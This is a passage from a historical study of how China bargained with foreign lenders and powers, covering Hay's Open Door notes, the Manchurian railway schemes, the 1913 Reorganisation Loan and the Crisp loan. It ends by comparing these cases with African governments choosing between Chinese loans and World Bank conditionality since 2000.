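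Britain, France, Japan, Russia and Germany had each made their promises depend on the others, so one open refusal would have released them all. Hay dealt with this by announcing on March 20, 1900, that he had satisfactory assurances from all six powers and considered them "final and definitive". In a dispatch published by the State Department, he had his ambassadors convey the president's "sincere gratification". No power contradicted him, since doing so would have meant admitting that it planned to shut out other nations' trade. Hay's biographer, whom Wood quotes, compared this to asking everyone at a meeting who believed in telling the truth to stand up: "the liars would not have kept their seats."

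### China's part in the exchange

Hay did not consult China. The U.S. Department of State's *Correspondence concerning American commercial rights in China* has a section for each of the six powers and none for China. On March 22, two days after his announcement, Hay instructed Edwin Conger, the American minister in Beijing, to tell the Chinese foreign office that the powers had renewed their assurances not to interfere with "the integrity of the Chinese Empire". But the powers had written about customs duties and shipping. In May Conger reported that the Chinese government seemed too busy with the Boxers to respond.

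Wu Tingfang, China's minister in Washington, had been speaking to American business audiences about the Open Door idea since the spring of 1899. He told them that China already treated all nations alike, and he suggested that the United States might extend to Asia the Monroe Doctrine, its warning to European powers to stay out of the Americas. His listeners liked this, but he also asked them to open their own door, because American law had barred Chinese laborers since 1882.

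Chang describes how Chinese officials looked for a power to mediate when the Boxers besieged the foreign legations in June 1900. Some proposed Japan, which had sent the most troops. Others preferred Britain, because it could restrain Russia, while China's minister in St. Petersburg recommended Russia. At first few thought of the United States. The main exception was Liu Kunyi, the viceroy at Nanjing, who trusted it because it had never seized Chinese territory. He and Zhang Zhidong, the viceroy at Wuchang, kept the Yangtze provinces out of the war and asked Hay to help keep foreign forces out.

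Hay sent the powers a second circular on July 3, 1900, saying that the United States wanted a settlement that would "preserve Chinese territorial and administrative entity" and keep trade equal in every part of the empire. This went well beyond the notes of 1899, but it only stated American policy, and no other power had promised to support it. Hay chose the word "entity" carefully. According to Wood, the lawyer John Bassett Moore, who knew Hay, thought he avoided "administrative integrity" because the phrase suggested honest officials. Another writer believed that China had no integrity left to preserve after the leases of 1898.

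On July 19 the emperor asked McKinley to take the lead in restoring peace. McKinley offered to help "with the assent of the other powers", so any of them could stop him. Li Hongzhang then asked the American consul in Shanghai whether the United States would persuade the allies not to advance on Beijing if the court let the besieged ministers communicate with their governments. Hay refused to bargain, replying that communication with the ministers was a right. By the end of July Li had decided that American mediation was empty talk. The United States sent five thousand soldiers to join the army that relieved the legations.

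Later that year the American navy wanted a base on the coast of Fujian province, and McKinley and Hay endorsed the request. China refused, quoting the principles of the Open Door.

### Zhang Zhidong's offer of Manchuria

Russia had occupied Manchuria during the Boxer crisis, and in February 1901 it presented terms for handing the region back. China would need Russian consent to grant any other power concessions for railways, mines or industrial enterprises in Manchuria, Mongolia or Xinjiang, and it could not build railways there itself. Li Hongzhang was willing to sign a slightly revised version.

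Liu and Zhang objected that every other power would then demand the same in its own sphere, and Japan and Britain let China know that they might. This threat had hurt China in 1898, when each lease led to another, but in 1901 it helped because it gave every governor whose province lay in a foreign sphere a reason to oppose the treaty. On March 23 the court told its envoy not to sign, and early in April Russia dropped the demands, though its troops stayed.

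Hay had warned China's minister of the "extreme danger" of a private deal with Russia. But he had also told Japan that the United States was not prepared, alone or with others, to defend China's integrity by any demonstration hostile to another power. The British and Japanese protests probably mattered much more than Hay's warning.

While the court was still deciding, Zhang suggested opening Manchuria to all the powers. They could mine, build railways and set up industries there, which would give them a reason to keep Russia from taking it. China could not hold Manchuria with its army, he argued, but it might do so by "employing the commercial force of the powers". The court told its ministers to make this offer to Japan, Britain, Germany and the United States in return for their help in reaching satisfactory terms on Manchuria.

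No power accepted the offer. Japan said that it wanted no privileges in Manchuria and would do nothing in exchange for them. Britain would do no more than oppose a secret treaty. The German chancellor had just told his parliament that Manchuria's fate was "a matter of absolute indifference to Germany". When Liu tried again, the Americans asked for the opening of all China instead. The court had also weakened the offer by insisting that Russian troops leave first, which meant that the foreign investors whom Zhang wanted as a shield would have arrived only after the danger had passed.

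### Did the Open Door policy protect China?

Many Americans credited Hay with stopping the partition of China. If they were right, his notes kept several powers active throughout the country and preserved the rivalry on which Chinese officials relied. Trade in Manchuria offers some support. The American consul there valued American sales at more than $5 million in 1899. American Foreign Relations reports the historian Michael Hunt's finding that Chinese officials encouraged this trade to offset Russian domination. They could not have done so if Russia had surrounded the region with its own tariff.

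Hay probably did not prevent a partition, however, because rivalry among the powers had already eased by the summer of 1899. That was partly why he thought it safe to act. Earlier that year China had turned down Italy's demand for a harbor, even though Britain supported it.

*Defining and Defending the Open Door Policy* (Cullinane, 2016) describes Hay's achievement as an agreement with six imperial powers to guarantee free trade in Chinese ports. On this view, foreign powers agreed on how to share access to China without consulting it. Chang reports that many Chinese reformers and revolutionaries thought the policy hardly better than partition. They argued that China should open its ports by its own choice rather than at foreign demand.

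The Open Door agreement differed from the one HSBC and the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank had made in 1895 to share China's loans. The powers promised not to shut out one another's merchants, which kept American, British and Japanese firms competing for Chinese customers. This benefited people buying cotton cloth in Shandong, but it did not help a government looking for someone to build a railway there, because Hay had left the railway monopolies alone.

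Wood thought the policy had become "little more than a diplomatic fiction". Hay privately conceded much of this in late 1900, writing that Americans did not want to rob China but would not let him "interfere, with an army, to prevent others from robbing her". He added, "Besides, we have no army." Hay's message to Japan a few months later and the failure of Zhang's offer both support Wood's view, at least for Manchuria, where Russia had an army. Elsewhere the promises required little of the powers, and breaking them would have annoyed several governments at once.

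### American money for Manchuria

After defeating Russia in 1905, Japan took over the lease of Port Arthur and the southern part of the Russian railway, which became the South Manchuria Railway. China got Manchuria back with a Japanese railway in the south and a Russian one in the north, each with its own guards.

Chinese officials now wanted a third party with money. Hunt's *Frontier Defense and the Open Door* (1973) treats their search as a Chinese policy for holding a border region, and not just as an episode in American expansion. Hunt used both Chinese and American records. According to ChinaFile's *Our Mission in China* (1984), a review of his later and broader book, no earlier comprehensive study had examined both together. Zhang had already tried to bring foreign business into Manchuria in 1901, although the American records can make it seem that ambitious diplomats and bankers took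 the initiative. Chinese hopes of American help were older still. Hunt writes that Li Hongzhang relied on former president Ulysses Grant to mediate in a dispute with Japan, and was bewildered when Grant failed to win his party's nomination in 1880.

American investors had disappointed China too. In 1898 an American company won the contract for a railway from Canton to Hankow, then sold some of its shares to Belgians. Zhang and others suspected the Belgians of acting for France and Russia, and China canceled the contract in 1905. Liang Qichao, a reformer living in exile, concluded that China should raise the money for an important railway from several countries separately, so that none could control it.

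Tang Shaoyi, who had gone to school in Connecticut as a boy, still wanted American capital. In 1907 he became governor of Fengtian, the southernmost province of Manchuria. That August he and Willard Straight, the American consul-general in the provincial capital, planned a Manchurian bank with $20 million of American money, which would have supported the currency and paid for railways and mines. Straight sent the plan to Edward Harriman, a railroad magnate who had almost obtained a half share in the South Manchuria Railway in 1905 before the Japanese government changed its mind. Harriman declined after a financial panic hit New York that autumn.

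In November 1907 China hired a British firm to build a railway to Fakumen, west of the Japanese line. Japan claimed that China had promised in 1905 not to build any railway parallel to that line, but China denied having made a binding promise. The firm asked the British government for support, but Britain had been Japan's ally since 1902 and refused. China lost a willing builder because of an alliance between two other powers, much as the Ottomans lost Ernest Cassel's loan in 1910.

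In 1908 the United States decided to return about $11 million of its share of the Boxer indemnity. Tang traveled to Washington, officially to give thanks. He hoped to use the money to back a much larger loan for Manchuria, but the Americans wanted China to spend it on sending students to the United States. On November 30, the day Tang arrived, Secretary of State Elihu Root exchanged notes with the Japanese ambassador, Takahira Kogorō, in which both governments supported the status quo in the Pacific and the Open Door. President Theodore Roosevelt knew that Japan had far more power in Manchuria than the United States did, and he did not want a quarrel over it.

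Tang also lost his support at home. The emperor and Cixi had both died two weeks earlier, and in January the new regent dismissed Tang's patron, Yuan Shikai. Tang went home without a loan.

### Knox's railway plan and the agreement of 1910

William Howard Taft, who became president in March 1909, was keener to promote American investment abroad. Straight left the government to represent a group of New York banks, which were also pressing for a share in a European loan to China. In October 1909 he reached a preliminary agreement with Xiliang, the viceroy of Manchuria, for a railway of about 750 miles from Jinzhou, near the coast, to Aigun on the Russian border. Americans would finance it and a British firm would build it. The line would cross both spheres and compete with both foreign railways.

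In November Taft's secretary of state, Philander Knox, went further, proposing that the powers jointly lend China enough to buy the Russian and Japanese railways and that they supervise the lines until China repaid the loan. If this proved impossible, they could support the Jinzhou–Aigun line together. Knox thought Russia might sell because it was heavily in debt and its railway was losing money.

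The plan would have suited China. Although China would still have faced a combination of lenders, most of them had no troops in Manchuria and little reason to annex it. Abdulhamid had made a similar choice in 1881, when he accepted a council of bondholders to avoid a commission of governments.

Knox needed both owners to sell, however. Japan had fought a war for its railway and did not want to sell it. The other powers had reasons not to press the owners. Britain was allied with Japan and had settled its Asian disputes with Russia in 1907, while France was Russia's ally and main lender. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, politely suggested postponing the matter. In January 1910 Japan and Russia both rejected the plan.

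On July 4, 1910, Russia and Japan signed an agreement to maintain the status quo in Manchuria and avoid harmful competition over railways there. In a secret convention, they confirmed the border between their spheres, promised not to obstruct each other's interests, and agreed to consult on joint measures if anyone threatened those interests. Seven weeks later, Japan annexed Korea.

Russia and Japan, recently at war, had first divided Manchuria in a secret agreement of July 1907, a month before Tang and Straight planned their bank. Tang was seeking a counterweight to two powers that had already settled their main differences. Knox later gave them a common grievance by trying to buy out both at once. This probably made their understanding firmer and gave them a reason to show it in public.

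The Jinzhou–Aigun railway failed even though China had a lender and a builder, and the court had approved the contract. Russia objected to a line that ended at its border, and Japan wanted a share in it. The bankers would not risk their money against both without stronger backing than Taft was prepared to give. China still bought only about 1 percent of American exports, so the United States lost very little when a deal fell through, and China had little leverage over it.

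Persia, now Iran, lost much of its leverage in the same years. The shah had borrowed from both Britain and Russia, although a Russian loan of 1900 barred him from borrowing elsewhere without Russia's consent until he repaid it. In August 1907 the two powers divided the country into spheres of influence. Russia took the north, including Tehran, and Britain took the southeast, next to its Indian empire, with a neutral zone between them. Each promised not to seek railway, banking or telegraph concessions in the other's sphere. They declared respect for Persia's independence but told its government about the agreement only afterward. Persia's parliament, like Tang, then turned to an American, Morgan Shuster, who arrived in May 1911 to run the treasury and tried to collect taxes from rich Persians under Russian protection. In November Russia demanded his dismissal and sent in troops. Britain did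 not try to stop it, and Shuster left in January 1912.

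## The banking consortium and China's Reorganisation Loan, 1909–1913

While Philander Knox was trying to buy out the Manchurian railways, the New York banks that Willard Straight represented were trying to join the group that made most of China's loans. HSBC and the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank had shared that business since an 1895 agreement. According to Fitzpatrick, Britain accounted for 41 percent of the Qing government's foreign debt up to 1911, Germany 22 percent, France 14, Russia 7.5, Belgium 6.5 and the United States 3.

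The two banks tried to keep smaller lenders from Belgium, Austria-Hungary, Japan and Russia out of the market. France and the United States were harder to exclude, because they protested against the monopoly and their bankers had money. The group admitted the French Banque de l'Indo-Chine in May 1909 and an American group led by J. P. Morgan in November 1910.

### Article XVI and the admission of Russia and Japan

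In April 1911 the four groups agreed to lend the Qing government money for currency reform and industrial development, some of it in Manchuria. Article XVI of the agreement gave them first preference on further loans. China also had to invite them first if it wanted foreign investors in the Manchurian businesses that the loan would support.

A right of first refusal discourages other lenders from making offers, even though the borrower can still talk to them. A bank can spend months preparing an offer and then lose the business to a group that matches its terms, so it may decide not to make one. China could therefore expect fewer rival offers, even if it formally remained free to seek them.

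In July 1911 Japan complained that the article gave the four groups "preferential rights of the most comprehensive nature". It did not want outsiders to have priority for business in southern Manchuria, and Russia had the same worry about northern Manchuria. Russia asked the groups either to open Chinese loans to competition, which would have meant dropping the article, or to let Russian bankers join them.

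Russia and Japan had little money to lend. Franz Urbig, who chaired the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank, warned Charles Addis of HSBC in February 1912 that they were not "moneylending countries" and would bring their foreign policies into the group. Addis sympathized, but he saw no other way around Russian and Japanese objections. According to Urbig, the American, British and French governments hoped that membership would restrain Russia and Japan in Manchuria. In March the groups agreed to admit the Russo-Asiatic Bank and the Yokohama Specie Bank, which the Russian and Japanese governments had chosen. They later turned down Austria-Hungary, which had no sphere of influence in China and could do less damage from outside the consortium.

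Russia and Japan joined the consortium mainly to influence how China spent other countries' money. Edward Grey told the House of Commons, in a written answer in Hansard, that each of the six groups was entitled to an equal share of any loan. Each group needed its own government's approval before it could agree to terms. China now had a single lender for large loans, and any of the six governments could hold up the money.

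### The option of March 1912

By then the Qing dynasty had fallen. When the revolution began in October 1911, the government asked the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank to buy 5 million marks of bonds to pay for weapons. The bank was willing at first, if China paid 7 percent and bought the weapons from German firms. It changed its mind within days because HSBC had decided not to lend to anyone during the fighting. Nobody knew who would form the next government, and the bankers did not want to have financed its enemies.

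The emperor abdicated in February 1912, and Yuan Shikai became president of a republic that was almost out of money. On March 2 his finance ministry told the four groups that it needed 1,185,000 taels at once and had 170,000. William Calhoun, the American minister in Beijing, described the bargaining that followed in a dispatch to the State Department, *The American Minister to the Secretary of State*.

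The groups agreed to advance 1.1 million taels. In return, on March 9 Yuan gave them an option to supply the monthly sums his government would need until the summer, and another to make a much larger loan to reorganize the government, "provided that their terms are equally advantageous with those otherwise obtainable". This proviso gave China some protection, since a better offer from another lender would have released it from that commitment.

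Three days later the groups' head offices also asked for a promise that China would negotiate with nobody else until they had issued the reorganization loan, which would take five years. The groups' own agents in Beijing pointed out that this would create a monopoly, and thought the groups could get such a promise only if their four governments supported them.

On March 14 Yuan signed an agreement with an Anglo-Belgian syndicate for £1 million, repayable in a year. The syndicate paid £97 for each £100 of debt and charged 5 percent interest, so China paid about 8.2 percent for the money. The groups were offering to buy nine-month treasury bills at 95½, less 1 percent for charges, or about 7.8 percent a year. Yuan was apparently willing to pay slightly more to have a second lender, particularly as the syndicate also planned a larger loan. The Ottomans had made a similar choice when they took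 the German loan in 1910.

Straight called this a breach of the March 9 letters. He had a reasonable case, since the syndicate's terms were no cheaper than the groups'. Calhoun also thought that unchecked borrowing would bankrupt China, and that some governments would welcome bankruptcy because it would force foreigners to intervene. He and his colleagues from the other powers decided to protest jointly to Yuan.

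The Eastern Bank of London, which took part in the syndicate, lost the British government's support. In Sutton (1912), a letter to the Foreign Office, the bank's manager complained that officials had made the bank a promise on February 3 and withdrawn it only on March 14, after the bank had arranged the loan. The Foreign Office denied that it meant to support HSBC exclusively. But Fitzpatrick found that Addis had asked in early March for a promise to support no other group, and that officials had agreed after some hesitation.

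### The control conditions

The groups planned to lend China £60 million over five years and to stop paying the installments if the country became unstable. In the spring of 1912 they set out their main conditions:

- China would not borrow from anyone outside the group.
- Foreign officials would countersign every withdrawal of loan money, and foreign auditors would check how the government spent it. Foreign experts would supervise any industrial projects.
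- Foreign officials would manage the collection of any revenue that China pledged, which meant the maritime customs and the salt tax.

The banks would have to approve all of these appointments.

Foreigners already ran the customs, so the salt tax was the new element. Tang Shaoyi, the republic's first premier, had told the bankers that it brought in about 47 million taels a year, and they believed better management could easily double this. China had already pledged the salt tax to the Boxer indemnity, so new lenders would have good security only if the revenue grew, and they did not trust Chinese officials to increase it.

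The bankers disagreed about how visible their control should be. Addis feared that open supervision would humiliate the new government and cause uprisings in the south. He suggested that the Chinese state employ the foreign supervisors itself, with one finance officer able to veto spending. Heinrich Cordes, the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank's agent in Beijing, thought even the original conditions too mild and wanted foreigners to control all of China's finances for some years. The group opened with its blunter demands and kept Addis's plan in reserve.

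Tang refused foreign control of spending "with visible outrage". Chinese ministers argued that such conditions released them from any promise to deal only with the group. They seemed to give way in May, but news of the terms set off protests in Canton. The revolutionary general Huang Xing called foreign supervision the "death of China" and asked the public to replace the loan with donations.

The group's newest members caused further delay. Russia did not want the other banks to compete for railways in Manchuria, Mongolia and Turkestan, and it did not want China to spend the loan on forts and railways near the Russian border. Japan asked for recognition of its special interests in southern Manchuria. Grey had at first been sympathetic, but in May he told the Commons (Hansard) that Britain would not approve a loan that closed Manchuria and Mongolia to British trade. In June the six groups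 met in Paris and failed to agree. Russia and Japan reserved the right to leave if China used the money for purposes they opposed.

The delay left China short of money. On June 12 its finance minister told the group that the government still needed 21.1 million taels that month. The group advanced 6 million, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard's *Chinese Loan*. The minister had warned that he would apply to other lenders if the group could not promise the whole sum, and in July he repeated that the government might have to find the money elsewhere. In a note that month, Britain replied that the six powers would approve no loan that departed from the general lines of the bankers' conditions.

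### The Crisp loan

Charles Birch Crisp, a London stockbroker, thought he did not need the powers' approval. His agent had signed a preliminary agreement in Beijing on July 12, and on August 30 China agreed to borrow £10 million from his syndicate at 5 percent for forty years. Crisp had promised to pay the first £500,000 by the end of September.

Grey (1912), in a dispatch to Beijing, records Crisp's visit to the Foreign Office on September 10. An official named Gregory reminded Crisp that he had already been warned. Crisp replied that investors were ready to buy the bonds and that he did not see how the government could stop him. Gregory admitted that Britain could not put pressure on the syndicate, but said it could put "considerable pressure on the Chinese Government" and would do so at once. Crisp then promised to delay the issue and say nothing to the newspapers.

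In 1910 Ernest Cassel dropped his Ottoman loan when the Foreign Office objected. Crisp had less to lose, since he did not run a bank that depended on official goodwill abroad. On September 23 he gave notice that he was about to publish the prospectus, and later that week he offered the first £5 million to the public. The Spectator (1912) argued that Britain's pledges to the other powers obliged the Foreign Office to obstruct him, but that he had every right to take the financial risk.

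John Jordan, the British minister in Beijing, told Crisp's agent that the security was poor because the salt revenue did not yet cover even the Boxer indemnity (telegrams printed in Jordan and Grey, 1912). On September 25 Jordan gave Yuan a list of debts falling due. They came to nearly £10 million, including £5.5 million of the indemnity due before the following June, The Spectator reported. Even if Crisp sold the whole loan, almost all of the money would have gone to debts the government already owed.

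Yuan told Jordan that "vetoing outside loans must inevitably result in the ruin of China". Chinese officials had come to believe that Russia and Japan had joined the group only to keep China short of money and weak. Even so, the government kept asking the group for advances until September 21. The next day the bankers' agents rejected its latest proposals. The finance minister, Chen Jintao, said the break was final unless the banks changed their attitude. British officials discussed retaliating by calling in all of China's overdue payments, which would have bankrupted the country.

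On October 9 Francis Acland, a junior foreign minister, defended the policy in the Commons. He argued that if the powers competed, each would use its loans to win political advantages, as they had in the 1890s, and a string of careless loans would ruin China's credit (Hansard, *Chinese Loan*). He added that China was not free to borrow elsewhere while negotiating with the group, and that Crisp's loan did not properly guarantee how the money would be spent.

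The Irish MP Laurence Ginnell asked why the government did not set general conditions and let any lender who met them take part. Acland replied only that the powers had to act together. Ginnell's proposal would have dealt with the risk of careless lending and left China free to look for the lowest price, but it would not have prevented a power from using its own banks to gain influence. Russia and Japan would probably not have accepted it, since they cared more about having a say over the loan than about lending.

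The government also refused to publish the group's terms. Later in October, according to Hansard (1912), a minister said that the terms included no political conditions and that the financial conditions were for the bankers to disclose. Investors could not compare Crisp's prospectus with the offer their own government was supporting.

### China's return to the group

On November 6 Acland announced that China had resumed negotiations, according to a London report in the Auckland Star, *China's Finances* (1912). A few days later the eleven powers that had signed the Boxer settlement protested against China's pledge of salt revenue to Crisp, because the whole tax already secured the indemnity (United Press Association, *China's Internal Affairs*). Crisp could issue bonds in London without anyone's permission, but every holder of the earlier pledge could object to his security. According to Overlach,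 Crisp later gave up the privilege his contract had given him.

The British government denied having forced China back to the consortium. A minister told the Commons in January 1913 that the Chinese had returned "spontaneously", perhaps "because they found it difficult to borrow elsewhere" (Hansard (1913)). A critic had just pointed out that Britain and its partners had caused this difficulty.

China did gain something by holding out. The loan had shrunk from £60 million to £25 million, which meant less debt to the group and more business for other lenders. The parties also disagreed about how long the group's preference should last. The banks wanted a two-year preference on government financial loans and a six-month ban on any other loan that the government issued or guaranteed. The finance minister accepted the six-month ban, but only for loans agreed after December 1, 1912, which would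 have protected a Belgian contract of September 24 for a £10 million railway loan.

Britain noticed the gap and, in a memorandum of January 7, 1913, which the State Department published, doubted that Belgium could raise £10 million alone. It proposed that all six governments refuse to support anyone who helped finance the line. The Belgian company would then probably have to cancel its contract and hand the railway to the six groups in return for compensation. So even a date that the bankers conceded in the contract might not have helped China much.

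### Quarrels in the group and the American withdrawal

The loan almost failed again over who would fill the foreign posts. The first plan gave the salt administration to a Dane, the audit office to an Italian and the national loans department to a German. France objected to officials from countries outside the group. Russia demanded a post, Britain insisted on the salt administration, and Germany wanted a second post to make up for this. The German minister in Beijing suspected that France and Russia wanted the posts filled by nationality rather than merit so that Germany would be outnumbered. The Russians also wanted to settle their claims in Mongolia before they signed.

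In February 1913 HSBC was tempted to drop the other groups and make the loan with the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank alone. China might have benefited from a split, because two strong banks without Russian or Japanese partners could have agreed terms faster, and the remaining banks might have made their own offer. But HSBC stayed in the consortium. The quarrels within it gave China little leverage, because the members were competing for posts inside the Chinese government, not to offer cheaper loans.

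Calhoun, who had defended the group in March 1912, changed his mind and told Washington that it was "a combination of big powers with common interests to accomplish their own selfish ends". Woodrow Wilson, who became president on March 4, 1913, agreed. The bankers had told him that they would continue only if his government asked them to, and on March 18 he refused. He explained in *A Statement on the Pending Chinese Loan* that the loan's conditions seemed "to touch very nearly the administrative independence of China itself". He also objected to pledging "antiquated" taxes and having foreign agents collect them (Wilson 1913, *Pending Chinese Loan*). He worried that such a loan might one day oblige the United States to intervene in China by force.

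The American group withdrew two days later. Yuan formally thanked Wilson in a message that the State Department recorded on March 25. The American chargé in Beijing told the other ministers that he could take no further part. The German and Japanese foreign ministries suspected that Wilson was preparing an American loan on easier terms.

Such a loan would have given China a real alternative, but Wilson did not offer one. In his statement he promised American merchants and contractors better banking facilities, not money for the Chinese government. The other five groups took larger shares, with an equal share of the £25 million rising from about £4.2 million to £5 million. According to Hansard, Acland told the Commons on March 24 that the six ministers in Beijing, including the American, had unanimously approved the latest conditions on March 3. He announced no change in British policy. In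 his second term Wilson returned to the idea of a consortium.

On April 26, 1913, the five remaining groups signed the Reorganisation Loan.

| | Crisp loan, August 1912 | Reorganisation Loan, April 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £10 million, of which Crisp put £5 million on sale | £25 million |
| Interest | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Issue price | 95 | 90 |
| Main security | Surplus salt revenue | Salt revenue |
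| Foreign officials | No known provision | Posts in the salt administration, the audit office and the loans department |
| Attitude of the powers | The six governments opposed it | Five governments supported it |

The bonds were issued at 90 percent of face value and the banks kept six points, so China received £21 million for £25 million of debt. The Germans got their second post, in the salt administration, and the group overruled Russia's attempt to put an official in the audit office. The Chinese government would employ some of the foreigners, as Addis had proposed a year earlier.

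The loan also had opponents in China. Sun Yat-sen warned Addis that if Yuan signed without the National Assembly's consent, the provinces south of the Yangtze would not accept the debt. He predicted that Yuan would "use force to maintain his position". That summer several southern provinces rose against Yuan, who defeated them within weeks. Yuan had resisted foreign officials for a year, but the money was probably worth more to him than to the country that would repay it, because he could use it to pay his soldiers. China's leverage as a debtor was of limited use to its people while Yuan needed cash to fight his opponents at home.

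### Whose interests did the banks serve?

This loan is Fitzpatrick's main evidence in his dispute with Ghassan Moazzin over how far the banks served their governments. Moazzin argues that the banks wanted a stable China that could repay its loans, and that Chinese bankers and officials did much to shape the business. His *Sino-Foreign Business Networks* (2020) describes foreign and Chinese banks in the treaty ports as dependent on each other. Andrew Smith and Maki Umemura go further, regarding Addis as a liberal "cosmopolitan" capitalist and the consortium as an example of bankers who rose above national rivalry.

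Fitzpatrick argues against both accounts, using the archives of the banks and the foreign ministries. His best evidence is the bankers' correspondence with each other. In December 1911 Urbig opposed an advance of 3 million taels to Yuan because it might turn the rebels against the banks and endanger their staff, but he agreed to take part if the governments advised it. A few months later HSBC told its Beijing office that each group's agreement would depend on its government's approval. The bankers had also admitted Russia and Japan against Urbig's advice.

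However, the banks also had views of their own, often more cautious than those of the diplomats. Urbig disliked the two new members because they would not bring money. Addis worried that harsh conditions would cause unrest and put his loans at risk. He and Urbig remained on good terms through years of rivalry between their countries, and in January 1915, with Britain and Germany at war, Addis wrote that he did not believe it was "a good policy to crush Germany". This supports Smith and Umemura's portrait of him. But he was less liberal toward competitors, and in September 1912 he lobbied Grey to withhold support from Crisp, hoping to have the business "squelched".

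Moazzin is probably right about most of what the bankers wanted, and Fitzpatrick about how they got it. Any lender to a new and nearly bankrupt republic would have asked for good security, and some would have asked for a say in spending. Overlach, writing in 1919, considered financial control legitimate if it only protected the lender, and thought the results of the salt reform had vindicated it. Still, Crisp was willing to lend without foreign auditors and at a higher issue price. Commercial caution explains why the group did not match his offer, but the governments kept other lenders away.

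Fitzpatrick accepts Moazzin's point that Chinese officials bargained hard over interest, spending and their freedom to choose lenders, but attributes their limited success to the state of the treasury after two decades of war, revolution and indemnities. *Britain's Men on the Spot in China* (2012), by Koji Hirata, instead examines how British diplomats and bankers living in China shaped policy toward Yuan. Jordan's part in the Crisp affair suggests that this approach is useful. Grey gave the orders, but Jordan showed Yuan that £10 million would not be enough.

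## African borrowers between the World Bank and China since 2000

Before 1914 China could not find a lender strong enough to defy the combined powers. Since about 2000 it has itself been the new lender, financing roads, dams and railways for African governments that had relied mostly on Western aid agencies, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The Ottoman and Qing cases each depend on a few negotiations, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of an additional lender. Chinese money reached dozens of African countries at different times and in different amounts, so economists can check whether the World Bank demanded less of governments that received more Chinese money.

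### What the two lenders ask for

Member governments own the World Bank, and the United States has the most votes. In the 1980s the Bank began lending to countries in economic crisis in return for reforms such as privatization, spending cuts and devaluation. Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, separates the Bank's loan conditions into two kinds. A prior action is a step that the government must take before the Bank's board approves the loan, such as passing a new bankruptcy law. A benchmark only marks progress, and missing one does not stop the loan.

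In 1995 Algeria accepted 77 conditions for a loan of $150 million. The average for a World Bank project in Africa rose from 6.5 conditions in 1980 to 36.5 in 1988 and fell to 7.6 in 2013, according to Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*

Chinese state banks, mainly the China Exim Bank and the China Development Bank, usually lend for a particular project and require the borrower to hire Chinese contractors. They rarely ask for policy changes, but they do ask for security. *Is China eroding the bargaining power of traditional donors in Africa?* (Swedlund 2017) describes how Ghana financed its Bui Dam by agreeing to sell 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes of cocoa a year to a Chinese company for five years. The proceeds went into an account at the China Exim Bank, along with 85 percent of the income from the dam's electricity. The lender therefore held the pledged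 revenue itself, as the Ottoman Public Debt Administration had.

The Center for Global Development puts the average interest rate on Chinese loans at nearly double the World Bank's 2.10 percent, with shorter grace periods before repayment begins. Borrowers valued Chinese loans mostly for their speed and lack of policy conditions. A Tanzanian investment agency told one donor official that to have a road in 2012, a Western donor had to start in 2007, whereas the Chinese could start in 2011.

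Angola is the best-known example of a government that switched. When its civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank offered help with reconstruction if the government opened its markets, published more about its finances and stopped borrowing against oil. China offered a $2 billion loan, secured on oil and repayable over 17 years, and Angola took it. But Angola had plenty of oil revenue, and Swedlund doubts that it needed the Chinese loan to refuse the IMF.

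### How many conditions did Chinese aid remove?

Diego Hernandez, an economist at Heidelberg, was the first to measure the effect across many countries. For each of 54 African countries, he took the average number of conditions per World Bank project in each year from 1980 to 2013. He compared this with the aid China had committed to the country a year earlier. His model controlled for lasting differences between countries, changes that affected all of them in the same year, debt, income, growth and how often a country voted with the United States at the United Nations.

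Hernandez (2017) reports 15 percent fewer conditions "for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid". This appears to mean a rise of one log point, which multiplies aid by about 2.7. Hernandez measured aid on a logarithmic scale, and the earlier 2015 version gives a 16 percent drop per log point. The phrase cannot mean a 1 percent rise, because doubling the aid would then remove almost every condition. On the log-point reading, a country whose Chinese aid grew from $20 million to $54 million would face about 17 conditions instead of 20.

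Even this may be an overestimate. The 2015 table lists marginal effects, which in this type of model normally give the change in the number of conditions. The entry for Chinese aid is −0.153, or about a seventh of a condition fewer, but Hernandez appears to have treated it as a proportion. If the entries were proportions, adding one more policy area to a loan would nearly quadruple its conditions, and a modest rise in French aid would more than triple them. If they are counts, these changes would add one or two conditions, which is far more believable.

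The arrival of Chinese aid would still have mattered on this second reading. The aid figures seem to be in dollars rather than millions of dollars, so going from no Chinese aid to $47 million a year, the average for a low-income African country, is a very large increase on a logarithmic scale. That increase would be associated with two or three fewer conditions per project.

The evidence is also thinner than 34 years and 54 countries suggest. Figures for Chinese aid begin in 2000 and come from media reports, because China does not publish its aid by country. The main estimate therefore uses only 126 observations, each covering one country in one year. It excludes Angola, for which the database has no conditions. The effect loses statistical significance in one version of the model that leaves out the weaker control variables.

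The comparison with other donors is more persuasive. Aid from the large Western donors and Japan did not reduce World Bank conditions, and after 2000 French and British aid was associated with more conditions. These governments help run the Bank and have little reason to compete with it, whereas China had its own banks and aims. Hernandez expected middle-income countries, which can borrow more easily, to gain most from China's presence, but he found a reduction in conditions only in low-income countries.

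A government that dislikes reform may both turn to China and bargain harder with the World Bank. Comparing the Bank's conditions with the previous year's Chinese aid does not rule this out.

### Weaker effects and different ones

Maroof repeated the analysis for 132 countries, using better data on Chinese projects. She found that Chinese aid to Africa was associated with fewer prior actions, the conditions that can hold up a loan, but she found no significant link in other regions.

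A government's threat to borrow elsewhere should work only if the World Bank believes it. McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* tested this on 807 World Bank loans approved worldwide between 2004 and 2017. She judged how believable the threat was by counting a country's Chinese projects and comparing its votes at the United Nations with China's. Pakistan, with 280 Chinese projects and a voting record similar to China's, could more plausibly turn to Beijing than Argentina, which had 67 projects and a different voting record.

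Each additional Chinese project was associated with only about 1 percent fewer conditions overall, and about 3 percent fewer on public administration. Voting mattered more, with a country whose voting position was one standard deviation further from China's accepting about one more condition on public administration. Loans that had any such conditions averaged two. McLean also cites a 2020 study by Clarke and Dolan that found Chinese aid made no difference to how strict the Bank's conditions were.

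Swedlund surveyed 49 senior donor officials who ran aid programs in 15 African countries, and promised them anonymity. Only 20 percent said that the possibility of Chinese money reduced their agency's bargaining power, while 47 percent said it did not and 33 percent were unsure. Officials may not like to admit weakness, so she also asked how much they considered China in aid negotiations, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 3.2.

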